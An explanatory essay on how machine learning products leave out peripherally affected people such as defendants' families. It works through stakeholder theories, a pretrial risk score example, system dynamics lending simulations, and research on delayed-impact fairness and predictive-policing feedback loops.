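# Excluding peripherally affected people from machine learning product development, and the harms that result

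## Who peripheral stakeholders are and where they drop out of product development

Machine learning products are software systems that learn patterns from past data and use them to predict, rank or generate something. Hospitals, lenders, courts and employers buy them and staff operate them, but they also affect many people who do neither. A peripheral stakeholder is a person or group that a product affects but who is not its funder, maker or intended user. The term follows Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), based mostly at Google and DeepMind, who wrote of "peripherally impacted stakeholders" in *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* and gave the family of an arrested person as their example. They argued that companies often leave such people out when conceiving a product, while a different view of the problem could still lead to a different product. It is hard to establish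 whether a different view would have changed a given product, because nobody built the alternative.

### A pretrial risk score and the people it reaches

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and on what conditions. Before deciding, the judge sees a pretrial risk score, a number or category computed from records that estimates how likely the defendant is to miss court or be arrested again after release. The judge does not have to follow it. Martin and colleagues give COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, as an example, and trace it to criminal justice organisations' perceived need for better decisions about risk before trial.

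Suppose a county buys such a score from a vendor. It touches at least these people:

| Who | Role | How the score reaches them |
|---|---|---|
| County government | Product funder | Pays for the tool and for the jail beds |
| Vendor's finance and sales leaders | Product funders | Decide whether the product is worth building |
| Vendor's product managers and model designers | Product owners | Specify and build the score |
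| Judge | Intended user | Reads the score before ruling |
| Defendant | Decision subject, peripheral | Goes home or stays in jail |
| Defendant's children | Peripheral | Lose a parent's care and income during detention |
| Defendant's employer | Peripheral | Loses a worker, perhaps for weeks |
| Victims | Peripheral | May gain or lose safety |
| Neighbours | Peripheral | Live with whatever release and detention do to the area |

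The defendant is both a decision subject, meaning a person about whom a system makes or informs a decision, and a peripheral stakeholder, since defendants do not pay for the score, build it or use it. Several schools of thought, discussed below, would put the defendant closer to the centre. People can also belong in more than one row. In a domestic violence case, the victim may be the defendant's partner and may depend on the defendant's wages. *Value Sensitive Design*, an early paper on the design approach of that name, gives the example of an urban planner who runs a land-use simulation at work and lives in the area it models.

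### What is already settled when outsiders see a prototype

Development starts with the choice of a problem. The county may begin with a crowded jail, a release that ended badly and made the news, or a suspicion that judges treat similar cases differently. Each is a problem perception, meaning a gap that somebody sees between a need and the present situation. If the funder decides the problem is that judges lack good information about risk, a score is a natural answer. A defendant's sister might say instead that people miss court because they cannot get off work or find a babysitter, in which case a reminder and bus fare would help more than a score. Whoever chooses the problem also decides, often in the same meeting, that machine learning is a suitable tool for it.

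The next step is problem formulation, in which a team turns a broad aim into something that a model can predict or optimise. To predict a defendant's "risk", the vendor has to choose an outcome, such as a missed court date, a new arrest or a new conviction, and a period, such as six months or two years. It also has to decide whether a defendant who turned up an hour late counts as having missed court. Each choice yields a different score for the same person. The usual choice is a proxy label, a measurable quantity that the model predicts in place of what its makers care about. A new arrest, for instance, depends on where the police patrol as well as on what the defendant does. If the target variable records only the failures of released defendants, the model does not account for a lost job or a child placed in foster care, however common such losses are.

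The vendor next collects past cases from the county's records, which show whether a released defendant returned to court but cannot show whether a jailed one would have. Courts record charges, dates and prior convictions for other purposes, and may have no field for the number of children at home. Martin and colleagues complain that teams often decide based on the available data, when what matters may be outside it.

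During modelling, designers choose a type of model and the cut-offs between low, medium and high risk. The cut-offs matter more to the defendant. Lowering the cut-off for "high" flags more people who would have returned to court anyway, while raising it lets through more people who will not return. Designers who set it are therefore judging how bad a needless fortnight in jail is compared with a missed hearing or a new offence. The defendant's employer and the victim may well disagree about that, and the designers may not have asked either of them.

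The team then tests the model by comparing its predictions with outcomes in cases it has not seen. They may repeat the comparison by race and sex, and they watch a few judges use the screen. All of these tests measure success at the target the team chose earlier. A score can pass every one even if detention costs households more than it saves the county, because the target doesn't include the cost to households. At release, the county signs off and trains its judges, and a family may first hear of the score at a bail hearing. Martin and colleagues point out that a deployed product changes the needs, goals and beliefs of the people around it, whether or not it was aimed at them, and that these changes feed back into the system.

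Suppose the vendor invites residents to look at a working prototype, somewhere between modelling and testing. The residents can still change the wording of the report and the layout of the screen, and they can ask for a way to contest errors in the record. They may be able to move the cut-offs. The target variable could in principle change too, but the vendor would have to get new labels, retrain and retest the model, and justify the delay to the county. The choice of problem is even harder to change. A resident who thinks the county should pay for court reminders is in effect asking the vendor to sell a different product. Real projects don't follow this sequence strictly, and teams often go back from testing to data. But they can't go back to the choice of problem unless the funder agrees to pay for another product.

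Martin and colleagues list the early, high-stakes decisions that funders and owners make: which factors are relevant and how they relate, what product to deploy, who belongs on the core team, whether to use machine learning and which architecture, and who the target users and peripheral stakeholders are. Because people inside the project decide who counts as a peripheral stakeholder, a group they do not think of has no chance to object. Martin and colleagues count exclusion from the conception phase among four weaknesses of ordinary product development. The others are teams with too little diversity, the lack of a systems view, and unstated assumptions about causes. They argue that gaps in those assumptions make unfair outcomes more likely. They present the exclusion itself as an observation about the industry, without a count of projects.

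### Four literatures, four ways of drawing the line

The idea that designers should consider people other than users is older than machine learning. The best-known terms for it come from value sensitive design, an approach under development since the 1990s. *Value Sensitive Design* defines direct stakeholders as parties who interact with a computer system or its output, and indirect stakeholders as all others whom its use affects. One of its cases is a large display in a windowless office that shows live video of a public plaza. The office worker is a direct stakeholder, and the people crossing the plaza, who did not ask to be shown, are indirect stakeholders. Another case is computerised medical records, where the paper says designers considered insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses but gave too little regard to patients, an important group of indirect stakeholders.

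The term "stakeholder" comes from organisation theory. *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience* (Mitchell, Agle and Wood, 1997) reviewed three decades of definitions. A broad one, by the management scholar R. Edward Freeman (1984), includes any group or individual who can affect an organisation's objectives or is affected by their achievement. Some narrower definitions include only the groups a firm depends on for its survival. Max Clarkson's definition, also narrow, suits the pretrial case fairly well because it is based on risk and includes involuntary stakeholders, whom a firm's activities put at risk without their having chosen it.

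One common scheme divides stakeholders into primary and secondary. In ordinary business usage, primary stakeholders are those who deal with the firm economically, such as shareholders, customers, suppliers and employees. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) applies the two terms to artificial intelligence but defines them differently. It defines primary stakeholders as people whom a system clearly and directly affects. For child welfare algorithms, these include social workers, government officials and affected parents. Secondary stakeholders influence AI systems and are influenced by them, but have no direct contract with any system. They include striking Hollywood writers, the Reddit moderators who closed some 8,000 forums to protest against the company's data deals, and the activists, practitioners and data contributors whom the researchers interviewed.

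The fourth literature is the social construction of technology, a school in the sociology of science. Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, built on a principle then current among sociologists of knowledge, that one should explain accepted and rejected scientific beliefs by the same kinds of social cause. Applied to a product, this principle rules out "it was simply the best design" as an explanation of its shape. The school instead explains the shape through relevant social groups. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* counts a group as relevant when its members explicitly attach a meaning to the artefact. For the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s, the relevant groups included producers, young athletic riders, women cyclists and anti-cyclists, so the account of what the machine was included people who hated it and never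 rode it. Most important for peripheral stakeholders, *The Social Construction of Technology*, a discussion of the school's structure, argues that artefacts leave room for several possible designs, so whatever design results "could have been different". This does not establish that any particular group, if asked, would have changed the result.

Martin and colleagues borrow this last school's emphasis on how outsiders perceive problems and combine it with product companies' vocabulary. They sort people by their position in the development process into funders, owners, target stakeholders, and everyone on the periphery.

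The definitions place the defendant and the defendant's child as follows. Most of the placements are extrapolations from each literature's examples, and some are debatable.

| Scheme | What decides a person's place | Defendant | Defendant's child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value sensitive design | Interaction with the system or its output | Indirect, by analogy with patients | Indirect |
| Primary and secondary, business usage | Economic dealings with the firm | Secondary | Secondary |
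| Primary and secondary, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor | Clear and direct effect | Primary, by analogy with parents | Unclear |
| Social construction of technology | A shared meaning attached to the artefact | Relevant, if defendants discuss the score | Relevant only if aware of it |
| Martin and colleagues | Place in the development process | Not placed explicitly | Peripheral |

The defendant is thus a primary, secondary or indirect stakeholder, depending on the source. Some of this difference is only in terminology. Value sensitive design classifies stakeholders by their contact with the system, and a system can harm people who have no contact with it. The classification is still ambiguous, since a defendant who hears a score read out in court has arguably interacted with the system's output. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) resolves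 most of this ambiguity by describing indirect stakeholders as people who never or rarely interact with the system as end users.

But the disagreement also has practical consequences. A team that treats defendants as primary stakeholders and consults them may think it has dealt with everyone outside the courthouse, and never consider the children and employers. If it instead groups defendants with the neighbours as indirect stakeholders, a meeting with the neighbours can pass for consulting the whole group. Neither consultation can replace the other, because a defendant who gets a wrong score and a grandmother who takes in three children for a month know different things about its effects. It seems better to call both of them peripheral, because both are outside the process, and to keep "decision subject" as a separate term for the person the ruling concerns.

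The child in the table is hard to classify under either scheme. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor define a secondary stakeholder as someone who both feels and exerts influence, and a six-year-old exerts none on a risk score. In the social constructivist scheme, a family that does not know the score exists attaches no meaning to it and so does not form a relevant group, even though the score may have kept a parent in jail. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, a critique that extends the bicycle story to a later machine, faults the school for saying too little about its relevant social groups, and a fuller account of them would help in the pretrial case.

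### If an effect is enough, everyone qualifies

Defining stakeholders by effects can include too many people, because almost everything affects almost everyone a little. *Value Sensitive Design* concedes that in some designs one could probably count "every human as an indirect stakeholder of some sort". Mitchell and colleagues likewise argue that Freeman's definition could include virtually anyone and is bewilderingly complex for a manager to apply.

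Mass-market AI makes the objection stronger. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users affects far more people than a county's risk score does, including the people those users write to, work with and treat. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor ask whether everyone is a stakeholder in a public-facing system, and observe that design methods for including stakeholders were developed around small groups and community representatives. Even a modest system can affect many groups. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show that a language model that helps doctors take clinical notes affects patients, families, caregivers, insurers and hospital administrators.

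The standard reply accepts that everyone qualifies as an indirect stakeholder but gives some people priority. *Value Sensitive Design* suggests prioritising indirect stakeholders whom the system affects strongly, and large groups whom it affects somewhat. *Applying Value Sensitive Design to Location-Based Services* (2026) repeats this rule almost unchanged for apps that depend on where people are. It also suggests identifying these stakeholders by mapping the roads, footpaths, parks and neighbourhoods that the platform influences, then asking who moves through them.

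The rule gives sensible first results for the county. The defendant's children rank near the top because a month without a parent affects a few people strongly. The neighbours are included as a large group that is moderately affected, while a taxpayer in the next county drops out. However, the rule does not specify how to weigh the strength of an effect against the number of people affected, so it cannot help a vendor with money for one round of interviews choose between twenty families and a meeting for the whole district. A more serious problem is that designers apply the rule at the conceptual stage, when they have to estimate the strength of each effect by reasoning on their own. They will give low estimates to harms they do not know about, which are the harms they would need to consult outsiders to discover.

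Designers could let people nominate themselves as stakeholders. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020) uses a definition that includes those who "perceive themselves to be affected" by a system, so designers don't make the judgement alone. This makes the list longer, and it helps only people who know what is happening to them. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of people living near a nuclear plant that is about to melt down, who have a serious claim on the plant but may do nothing because they are unaware of the danger. A family that has never heard of the risk score is in a similar position. Self-nomination and the designers' own estimate miss different people, which is a reason to use both.

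Ziems and colleagues doubt that a formula exists, and suggest instead that designers consider who has little representation in design decisions, who is most likely to suffer harm now or over a longer period, and who might benefit in unplanned ways. They also advise designers to identify the most consequential groups early and keep them involved. The question about representation is the useful addition here, because a county prosecutor and a defendant's grandmother may be affected equally, but the prosecutor has easier access to the county executive.

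### An unaffected legislator and an affected prison owner

The opposite objection is that effects are the wrong test. Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026) make it in *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, using invented cases about a system, similar to the pretrial score, that predicts reoffending for sentencing judges. They state the position of value sensitive design as two premises: a person is a stakeholder of a technology if and only if they interact with it or it affects them, and a person's perspective deserves weight if and only if they are a stakeholder.

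The paper then tests the two premises on different people. A judge interacts with the system, so the judge's view uncontroversially counts. A legislator never touches it, and whether it affects them is harder to settle. Unhappy constituents might vote the legislator out, but some legislators could hold office for life. The legislator could face trial someday, but so could anyone, and if standing grows with the likelihood of facing the system, a corrupt legislator has more of it than an honest one. To avoid these complications, the paper introduces the divine alien legislator, a being the people of Earth have legitimately elected to make policy for them. It lives light years away, so no system on Earth can affect its livelihood, and it is indifferent to what happens here, though it will give its view on any policy question. By many reasonable accounts a designer ought to listen to it, but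 under the two premises it has no standing.

The alien example is deliberately absurd so that readers can set aside whether real legislators feel some effect and consider whether authority alone can give someone a place in design. The paper's real-world parallel is male legislators who vote on women's health.

The argument works only if its second premise is that *only* stakeholders' views deserve weight. A defender of value sensitive design can hold the weaker claim that stakeholders' views deserve weight and leave open whether other people's do too. The approach also allows public authorities to shape a project without being stakeholders. Friedman and colleagues distinguish stakeholders' values from the values that a project explicitly supports, which typically come from public processes or the terms of funding. The developers of UrbanSim, the simulation that the urban planner uses, committed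 to fairness, accountability and democracy in this way before anyone asked residents for their preferences. A legislature could likewise bind a risk score as a source of the project's values rather than as another affected party. Martin and colleagues instead include policy makers among the peripheral stakeholders whom companies leave out, which counts the legislator as a stakeholder but fits oddly with a term based on impact.

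A second invented case is a stronger objection to the priority rule. The owner of a for-profit prison has a large financial interest in the sentencing system, because a tool that overpredicts reoffending fills cells. The owner is therefore a stakeholder, and the rule gives them high priority because the effect on them is strong. Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues argue that the concept of a stakeholder gives no ground for leaving prison owners out, though they do not suggest that designers would actually invite them. The rule ranks people by how much they stand to gain or lose, which is different from how much their loss should count.

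### Rules for deciding whom to put first

Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues propose two repairs. The first is a test of legitimacy, under which a person is a legitimate stakeholder if and only if the system has a moral or contractual obligation to that person. This excludes the prison owner, who has no contract with the vendor and no moral claim beyond the basic ones that everybody has. It includes the alien, because the people elected it to make policy. The alien's inclusion does not quite follow. If somebody holds lawful office, a vendor should obey the rules they make, but it takes a further premise to show that the vendor has an obligation to the officeholder.

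An uncomfortable result of the legitimacy test is that peripheral stakeholders have to prove their claim and paying customers don't. The county passes at once because it has a contract. The defendant's child passes only after someone has shown that the vendor owes the child more than it owes people in general. The family has to make that case, which it can do, for instance, by pointing out that detention takes away the child's carer and that the child had no say.

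Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues take the legitimacy test from work by Phillips in organisation theory. Mitchell and colleagues offer a wider scheme that sorts stakeholders by three attributes: power over the firm, legitimacy of the relationship, and urgency of the claim. They compare a person with urgency alone to a mosquito "buzzing in the ears" of managers, while a person with all three attributes gets managers' full attention. The families in the pretrial case have a legitimate and urgent claim but no power, which makes them "dependent" stakeholders in this scheme. Mitchell and colleagues' own example is the oil spill from the tanker *Exxon Valdez* in Alaska, where local residents and sea birds had to wait until the state government and the courts took up their cause. They present the ranking as a description of whom managers do attend to, given what those managers perceive, and expressly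 decline to argue that managers should favour one class over another. As a description, it fits the families' case, since they drop out because nobody with power has adopted their claim.

The second repair draws on critical race theory, a body of scholarship on how law and institutions sustain racial inequality. Researchers who brought it into human-computer interaction hold that designers must give priority to groups that are systematically marginalised in the area the system deals with. This rule gives the designer a reason to side with a previously convicted person from a racial minority when that person and the prison owner disagree. It helps less in an ordinary county, where the person arrested, the victim and the neighbours may all belong to the same marginalised group and want different things from the judge.

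*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) ranks harms instead of people. It takes incidents from a public database, orders the harms by severity without giving them exact numbers, and measures how far each type is concentrated at the severe end. Political and physical harms were the most concentrated. This may be a reasonable guide for a regulator, but a vendor still choosing its target variable has no incidents of its own yet, and harms that stay inside a household seem less likely than others to reach a public database.

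A rule can also set the procedure without fixing how stakeholders are ranked. Friedman and colleagues ask designers to explain why they include each group and why they do not engage others, which can be equally important. The value sensitive design group's website, *About VSD*, describes a set of tokens for laying out stakeholders that includes a category for excluded ones. In the county's case, writing "we did not speak to families because the contract allowed six weeks" would at least give critics a stated reason to respond to. Children need a further provision, and *Value Sensitive Design* recommends that advocates speak for members of a group who cannot speak for themselves.

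When stakeholder groups disagree, designers can also use a method that Friedman and colleagues call value dams and flows. They first discard any option to which even a small share of stakeholders strongly objects, then favour the remaining options that many people like. This protects a small group with a great deal to lose, which a simple vote would not. It would also protect the prison owner, unless someone had already decided who may object. The method only works on options that have already been listed. If the county offers families a choice of three cut-offs, they can block one, but they can't choose court reminders because those aren't on the list.

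## Theory and simulation of how missing knowledge turns into harm

Martin and colleagues trace omissions such as the missing court reminders to what a product's makers believe about causes, and illustrate this argument with a small simulation of a lender. Two earlier mathematical papers, one on loans and one on police patrols, support part of this argument. Critics of the same research field offer a competing explanation, that companies may understand the harm but have no reason to stop it.

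### How a partial theory gets into a product

Martin and colleagues use "causal theory" to mean a person's mental model of what leads to a problem. For instance, a county official who buys a risk score may believe that defendants miss court because they don't take it seriously. The official may never have said so, and the vendor may have had no reason to ask.

The argument starts from the claim that every such theory, including the official's, is incomplete. Martin and colleagues treat society as a complex adaptive system, meaning many people and organisations that respond to their own surroundings and to each other, with nobody overseeing the whole. They compare it to an ant colony, in which no ant has the plan of the nest. People are also poor at reasoning about feedback, where an effect alters its own cause, and about delays of months or years.

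Funders and owners base their design decisions on their own theories. How they understand the problem determines the target variable, what they think causes it determines which factors the model includes, and where they think the effects end determines what anyone will measure. If they never write the theory down, nobody can test it or notice a gap.

People outside that boundary still react to the product. A defendant who spends three weeks in jail may lose a job, fall behind on rent, move in with a relative across the county and then miss a later hearing because of the journey. The court records the missed hearing, and the vendor retrains the score on that record. To the makers, the missed hearing looks like a correct prediction. Martin and colleagues do not estimate how much a partial theory adds to the risk of such outcomes.

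When a project leaves out the family of someone arrested, they argue, it loses the family's view of what the problem is, what causes it and what outcome would be fair. People can agree on one of these and disagree on another. The defendant's sister can agree with the county that missed hearings are the problem but disagree about the cause, and would rather have reminders and bus fare. Her objection affects which variables the model needs. An employer might accept the county's whole account of causes and still think it unfair to count an arrest that never led to a conviction, which affects which records the model may use. Somebody who thinks the real problem is the size of the jail might not want a score at all.

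The four weaknesses that Martin and colleagues find in product development (narrow teams, no systems view, unstated causal theories and the exclusion of peripheral stakeholders) can likewise be separated. A vendor could hire a more varied team, write down its assumptions and model the feedback without ever speaking to a family. Martin and colleagues treat the make-up of teams as beyond their scope. For the other three weaknesses, they propose "collaborative causal theory formation", in which makers and affected people work out a shared account of the causes before anyone settles on a product. A companion paper, *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020), describes current practice as ad hoc, informal and driven by intuition. Its main case is a health care algorithm that used past spending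 to measure need.

### Drawing a lender's theory

The tools they recommend come from system dynamics, a way of modelling problems through their feedback. Jay W. Forrester developed it in the 1950s, after working on control systems and aircraft simulators. He wanted to know why inventories and orders in supply chains kept swinging. Managers were causing the swings themselves because they did not allow for the effects of their earlier decisions.

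The simplest tool is the causal loop diagram, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. A plus sign on the arrow means that more of the cause brings more of the effect, and less brings less. A minus sign means that more of the cause brings less of the effect. Martin and colleagues draw a lender that decides by credit score, and their diagram has two loops:

- **Reinforcing:** borrowers → (+) payments made → (+) average credit score → (+) loans received → (+) borrowers
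- **Balancing:** borrowers → (+) loan defaults → (−) average credit score → (+) loans received → (+) borrowers

A reinforcing loop amplifies a change in either direction. When a group repays, its scores rise, it gets more loans and it has more chances to repay. A balancing loop, which has an odd number of minus signs, counteracts a change. When a group defaults, its scores fall, so fewer of its members get loans and fewer can default. This harms a group with many defaults because the loop works by shutting people out of credit. They then have fewer chances to build a score, and the reinforcing loop pushes the group's scores and lending down further.

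Two short parallel lines across an arrow mark a delay, such as the time before repayments raise a score. The causal graphs more common in fairness research often don't allow loops, so no path of arrows can return to its starting point.

System dynamics modellers also try to include every factor that matters to the problem, even those no one has data on. Leaving a factor out because data is missing amounts to assuming that its effect is zero, which Martin and colleagues call "probably the wrongest assumption of them all". Where measurements are missing, modellers can use estimates from people who know the situation, then vary them to see whether the result changes. For example, they could use a family's estimate of how long it takes to replace a lost job.

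### Stocks, flows and 1,000 borrowers

A stock and flow diagram turns the loops into a model a computer can run. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as the number of borrowers, and modellers draw it as a rectangle. A flow is the rate at which a stock fills or drains, and they draw it as a pipe with a valve. Pipes begin and end in clouds, which mark the edge of the model. In the lending model, one cloud supplies an unlimited number of would-be applicants. Borrowers who pay off their loans or default leave into other clouds and have no further effect.

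The number of borrowers O at time t is

O(t) = O₀ + ∫₀ᵗ (r − p − f) dt

where O₀ is the number at the start, r is the rate at which people receive loans, p the rate at which they pay them off and f the rate at which they default. The payoff rate is

p = O · x / y

where x is the probability that a borrower repays and y is the average length of a loan in years.

If 1,000 borrowers have five-year loans and the repayment probability is 0.8, then 1,000 × 0.8 / 5 = 160 people pay off their loans each year. If the probability is 0.6, only 120 do. The example assumes that everyone who does not repay defaults and that defaults are spread evenly over the same term, so the number of defaults per year is f = O · (1 − x) / y. Martin and colleagues do not give this equation. The table adds a ten-year loan for comparison.

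| Per year, with 1,000 borrowers | Repayment probability 0.8 | Repayment probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs, five-year loan | 160 | 120 |
| Defaults, five-year loan (assumed) | 40 | 80 |
| Payoffs, ten-year loan | 80 | 60 |
| Defaults, ten-year loan (assumed) | 20 | 40 |

Doubling the length of the loan halves the yearly defaults only at first. Suppose the lender makes 200 new loans a year to each group. With five-year loans, 200 people also leave each group every year, so the pool stays at 1,000. With ten-year loans, only 100 leave each year at first, and the pool grows towards 2,000. When it reaches that size, the group with the lower repayment probability is back to 80 defaults a year, but among twice as many borrowers. Its default rate is therefore 4% a year instead of 8%, and more people are making payments. This can raise the group's average credit score even though four in ten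 of its borrowers still eventually default.

### Two interventions with the same profit

Martin and colleagues imagine a lender that wants higher profits and more customers. A machine learning system suggests either halving the credit score needed for a loan or giving longer loans to people with lower scores. The simulation covers 20 years and introduces the change at year 10. Both changes raise the lender's cumulative profit over time, and the two profit curves are nearly identical.

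They then split the population into Group A, with a repayment probability of 0.8, and Group B, with 0.6. Both groups start from an average credit score of 550 and are otherwise alike. With the lower threshold, Group A's average score rises, Group B's does worse, and the gap between them widens. With adjusted loan lengths, both averages rise, especially Group B's, but a gap remains. A lender looking only at profit would have no reason to prefer either option, although Group B would have a strong reason to prefer the adjusted loan lengths.

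The comparison is weaker than it looks because the gap was widening anyway. Martin and colleagues also plot what happens with no intervention, and those curves nearly overlap the lower-threshold curves. They explain that a lower threshold brings in borrowers quickly and defaults follow, each with a large score penalty. This is plausible but can account for very little of the divergence in the graph. The simulation does show that longer loans improved on no intervention, while the lower threshold made little difference.

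Martin and colleagues also fix the repayment probabilities in advance, so a longer loan cannot change how likely someone is to repay. In practice, a longer loan might make repayment more likely by lowering the monthly payment, or less likely by leaving more years in which the borrower could lose a job. Their profit calculation assumes an average payment of $1,000 a month per borrower. If that figure holds for longer loans, someone who takes ten years to repay instead of five pays twice as much in total.

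In the story, both interventions came from the lender's own software. No borrower, family member or neighbour suggested longer loans or took part in building the model. The lender would have found the difference between the groups by splitting the population in two and running the simulation forward. The story is a good argument for taking a systems view and writing causal theories down, but it is not evidence that peripheral stakeholders would have supplied what the lender was missing.

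### Choosing which trend to worry about

Outsiders have a clearer role before the modelling starts, when somebody chooses the trend that the model should explain. System dynamics modellers plot this trend in a graph over time called the reference mode, which shows how people fear some quantity will change and how they want it to change. The graph includes a target, the present state and the gap between them. The chosen trend also limits the model, since modellers can leave out anything that does not help to explain it.

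The imaginary lender uses a graph of profit as its reference mode, and the two interventions look the same on it. Martin and colleagues use average credit scores instead, and on this measure the interventions differ. They acknowledge that this is a choice too, and ask whether all scores should rise, whether a rise is desirable if fewer people get loans, and whether financial well-being would be a better measure.

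A borrower's household might compare the loans by years in debt. By that measure the ten-year loan is worse, even though it did better on credit scores. The household could accept all the same equations and still reject the recommendation, because it disagrees with the makers about what a good outcome would be. The makers cannot settle that disagreement by rerunning the simulation with better data.

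System dynamics has also left people out. Forrester modelled the growth and decline of cities in his book *Urban Dynamics*, and critics objected that the model reflected his and his collaborators' assumptions and neglected people who had lived in those places. The field responded by developing ways to build models in groups. Martin and colleagues favour the approach that teaches community members to build the models themselves.

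### Fair lending rules that lower credit scores

They cite earlier, more rigorous work on delayed effects in lending. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) asked whether rules meant to protect a disadvantaged group leave it better off after one round of loans. They compared a bank that only maximises profit with two that maximise profit under a fairness rule. Demographic parity requires the bank to lend to the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires it to lend to the same share of those in each group who would repay.

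In their model a loan changes the borrower's own credit score. If ρ is the probability that a person with a given score repays, the expected change is

Δ = c₊ρ + c₋(1 − ρ)

where c₊ is the gain from repaying and c₋ the (negative) change from defaulting. Averaging this over everyone in the group, and counting people without a loan as unchanged, gives the change in the group's mean score. Liu and colleagues plot that change against the share of the group that gets loans and call the result an outcome curve. It rises while the bank lends to people likely to repay, reaches a peak, and falls as the bank goes further down the list. Beyond some lending rate the group's mean score drops below where it started, which they call active harm.

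The researchers tested the model on 301,536 credit scores from 2003, assuming that repayment raises a borrower's score by 75 points and default lowers it by 150. A loan then raises the borrower's score on average only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan needs an 80% chance of repayment to break even, so if it seeks profit it turns away some people whom a loan would have helped. Demographic parity made this bank lend to more black applicants, and it lowered the score cutoff so far that the group's average score fell. Equal opportunity did not lower the average. When the researchers raised the loss on a default to ten times the profit on a repaid loan, the bank became more cautious and none of the policies lowered the average.

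The same point values explain the worked example. With five-year loans, Group A gains 160 × 75 − 40 × 150 = 6,000 points a year, or 6 points per borrower. Group B loses 3,000, or 3 points per borrower. Group B's repayment probability of 0.6 is below the two-thirds line, so lending it more money on the same terms lowers its average score. Martin and colleagues do not print their own point values, so this calculation shows only the mechanism.

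Liu and colleagues prove that a well-meant rule can harm the people it is meant to protect when its designers ignore its later effects. This is the best-supported part of Martin and colleagues' argument. But the proofs also cast doubt on the conclusion that makers need outsiders, because Liu and colleagues found the problem with algebra and a data set, without consulting any borrowers. They also discuss a remedy that needs no consultation, in which a bank directly maximises the disadvantaged group's improvement, subject to a limit on lost profit.

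However, that remedy depends on an accurate model of outcomes, and borrowers might know things about those outcomes that the bank does not. The main version of the model assumes that refusal does a person no harm, but an applicant who went to a payday lender after being refused would disagree. Liu and colleagues also prove that fairness rules help a group in a wider range of cases if the bank underestimates how well that group repays. Whether a rule protects or harms people can therefore depend on whether their scores are wrong, and those who have paid rent on time for years without it appearing in a credit file may be the first to know of such errors.

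### Patrols that follow their own records

Feedback can also distort the data that a product learns from. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied software that uses crime records to decide where to send officers. In their simplest model one officer covers two neighbourhoods. An urn holds a ball of one colour for each recorded incident in neighbourhood A and of another colour for each in B. Every day somebody draws a ball, the officer goes to the matching neighbourhood, and if the officer finds a crime there another ball of that colour goes in. The chance that the next new ball belongs to A is

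n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

where n is the number of balls for each neighbourhood and λ its true crime rate. The formula contains n because officers find crime only where they go, and past records send them there.

If the true crime rates are 10% and 11%, the system eventually sends every patrol to the neighbourhood with 11%. If the rates are identical, it settles on a split that depends on chance and its starting records, instead of dividing patrols equally. Ensign and colleagues then ran a simulation with data from Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use in the two neighbourhoods with the most recorded incidents. Patrolling in proportion to crime would have sent 56.7% of officers to the neighbourhood with more crime, but the simulated urn eventually sent all of them there. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

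The proposed repair is to discard some of the incidents that officers discover, with a higher chance of discarding those from areas they visit more. If officers go to area A 90% of the time and area B 10% of the time, the system keeps an incident they discover in A with probability 0.1 and one in B with probability 0.9. The probability of visiting an area multiplied by the probability of keeping an incident found there is then 0.09 for both, so the number of records kept depends only on crime. With this filter, simulations of the commercial program PredPol fluctuated around the correct ratio.

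Again the researchers diagnosed the problem and devised a fix without asking anyone who lived in Oakland. But they assumed that officers and residents record crime at its true rate, though they cite considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime. They concede that the fix may stop working if that assumption is wrong. Residents could explain why people call the police on one street but not on the next.

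They might also reject the goal of sending each neighbourhood its proportionate share of police. *POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018), a paper on harms that fairness methods miss, points out that an even-handed allocation of officers can still hurt minorities if contact with the police is more dangerous for them. Filtering the records cannot correct for this danger because the records don't include it.

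### What later simulations added

Researchers have since built both problems into wider frameworks. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) places delayed impact within performative prediction, the study of predictions that change the outcomes they predict. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that limits the probability of returning a model with an unfair long-term effect. The user must choose both the probability limit and the long-term effect to consider.

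Another difficulty is that a lender sees repayment only from people it approved, and a court cannot observe whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) deals with this problem in a simulated lending environment. Earlier fairness-aware algorithms could not address unfairness in the whole population in that environment.

*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) drops the lending model's assumption that the supply of applicants is endless. In its simulator, groups that the lender keeps refusing apply less often. The study simulated 12,000 men and 12,000 women, drawing their starting circumstances from a standard income data set, and trained lending algorithms on different goals. An algorithm that equalised approval rates among creditworthy men and women met its target early and from then on behaved much like one trained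 only for profit. Approval rates stayed equal as fewer women applied, but the share of women receiving loans in a given round fell from a peak of about 5 to 7% to 1.8%.

When the researchers instead penalised the difference in average wealth, the gap almost closed, ending at 46.5 units compared with 1,181 under the profit-seeking algorithm. Nearly everyone received a loan at some point, and the lender kept about two thirds of the maximum profit.

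Palit and colleagues say work of this kind relies on simulation because ordinary credit data come from a single lending rule and do not follow people's repeated applications. They add that real-world tests of a rule expected to fail would be unethical and could break fair-lending law. They offer the simulator for comparing algorithms and warn against treating it as a universal recipe. Its central assumption is that refusals discourage a group at a certain rate, which is a causal theory about people who are not the lender's customers. The researchers chose the strength of this effect and made it the same for men and women. Refused applicants could have told them what they did next, such as giving up, waiting a year or borrowing from a relative.

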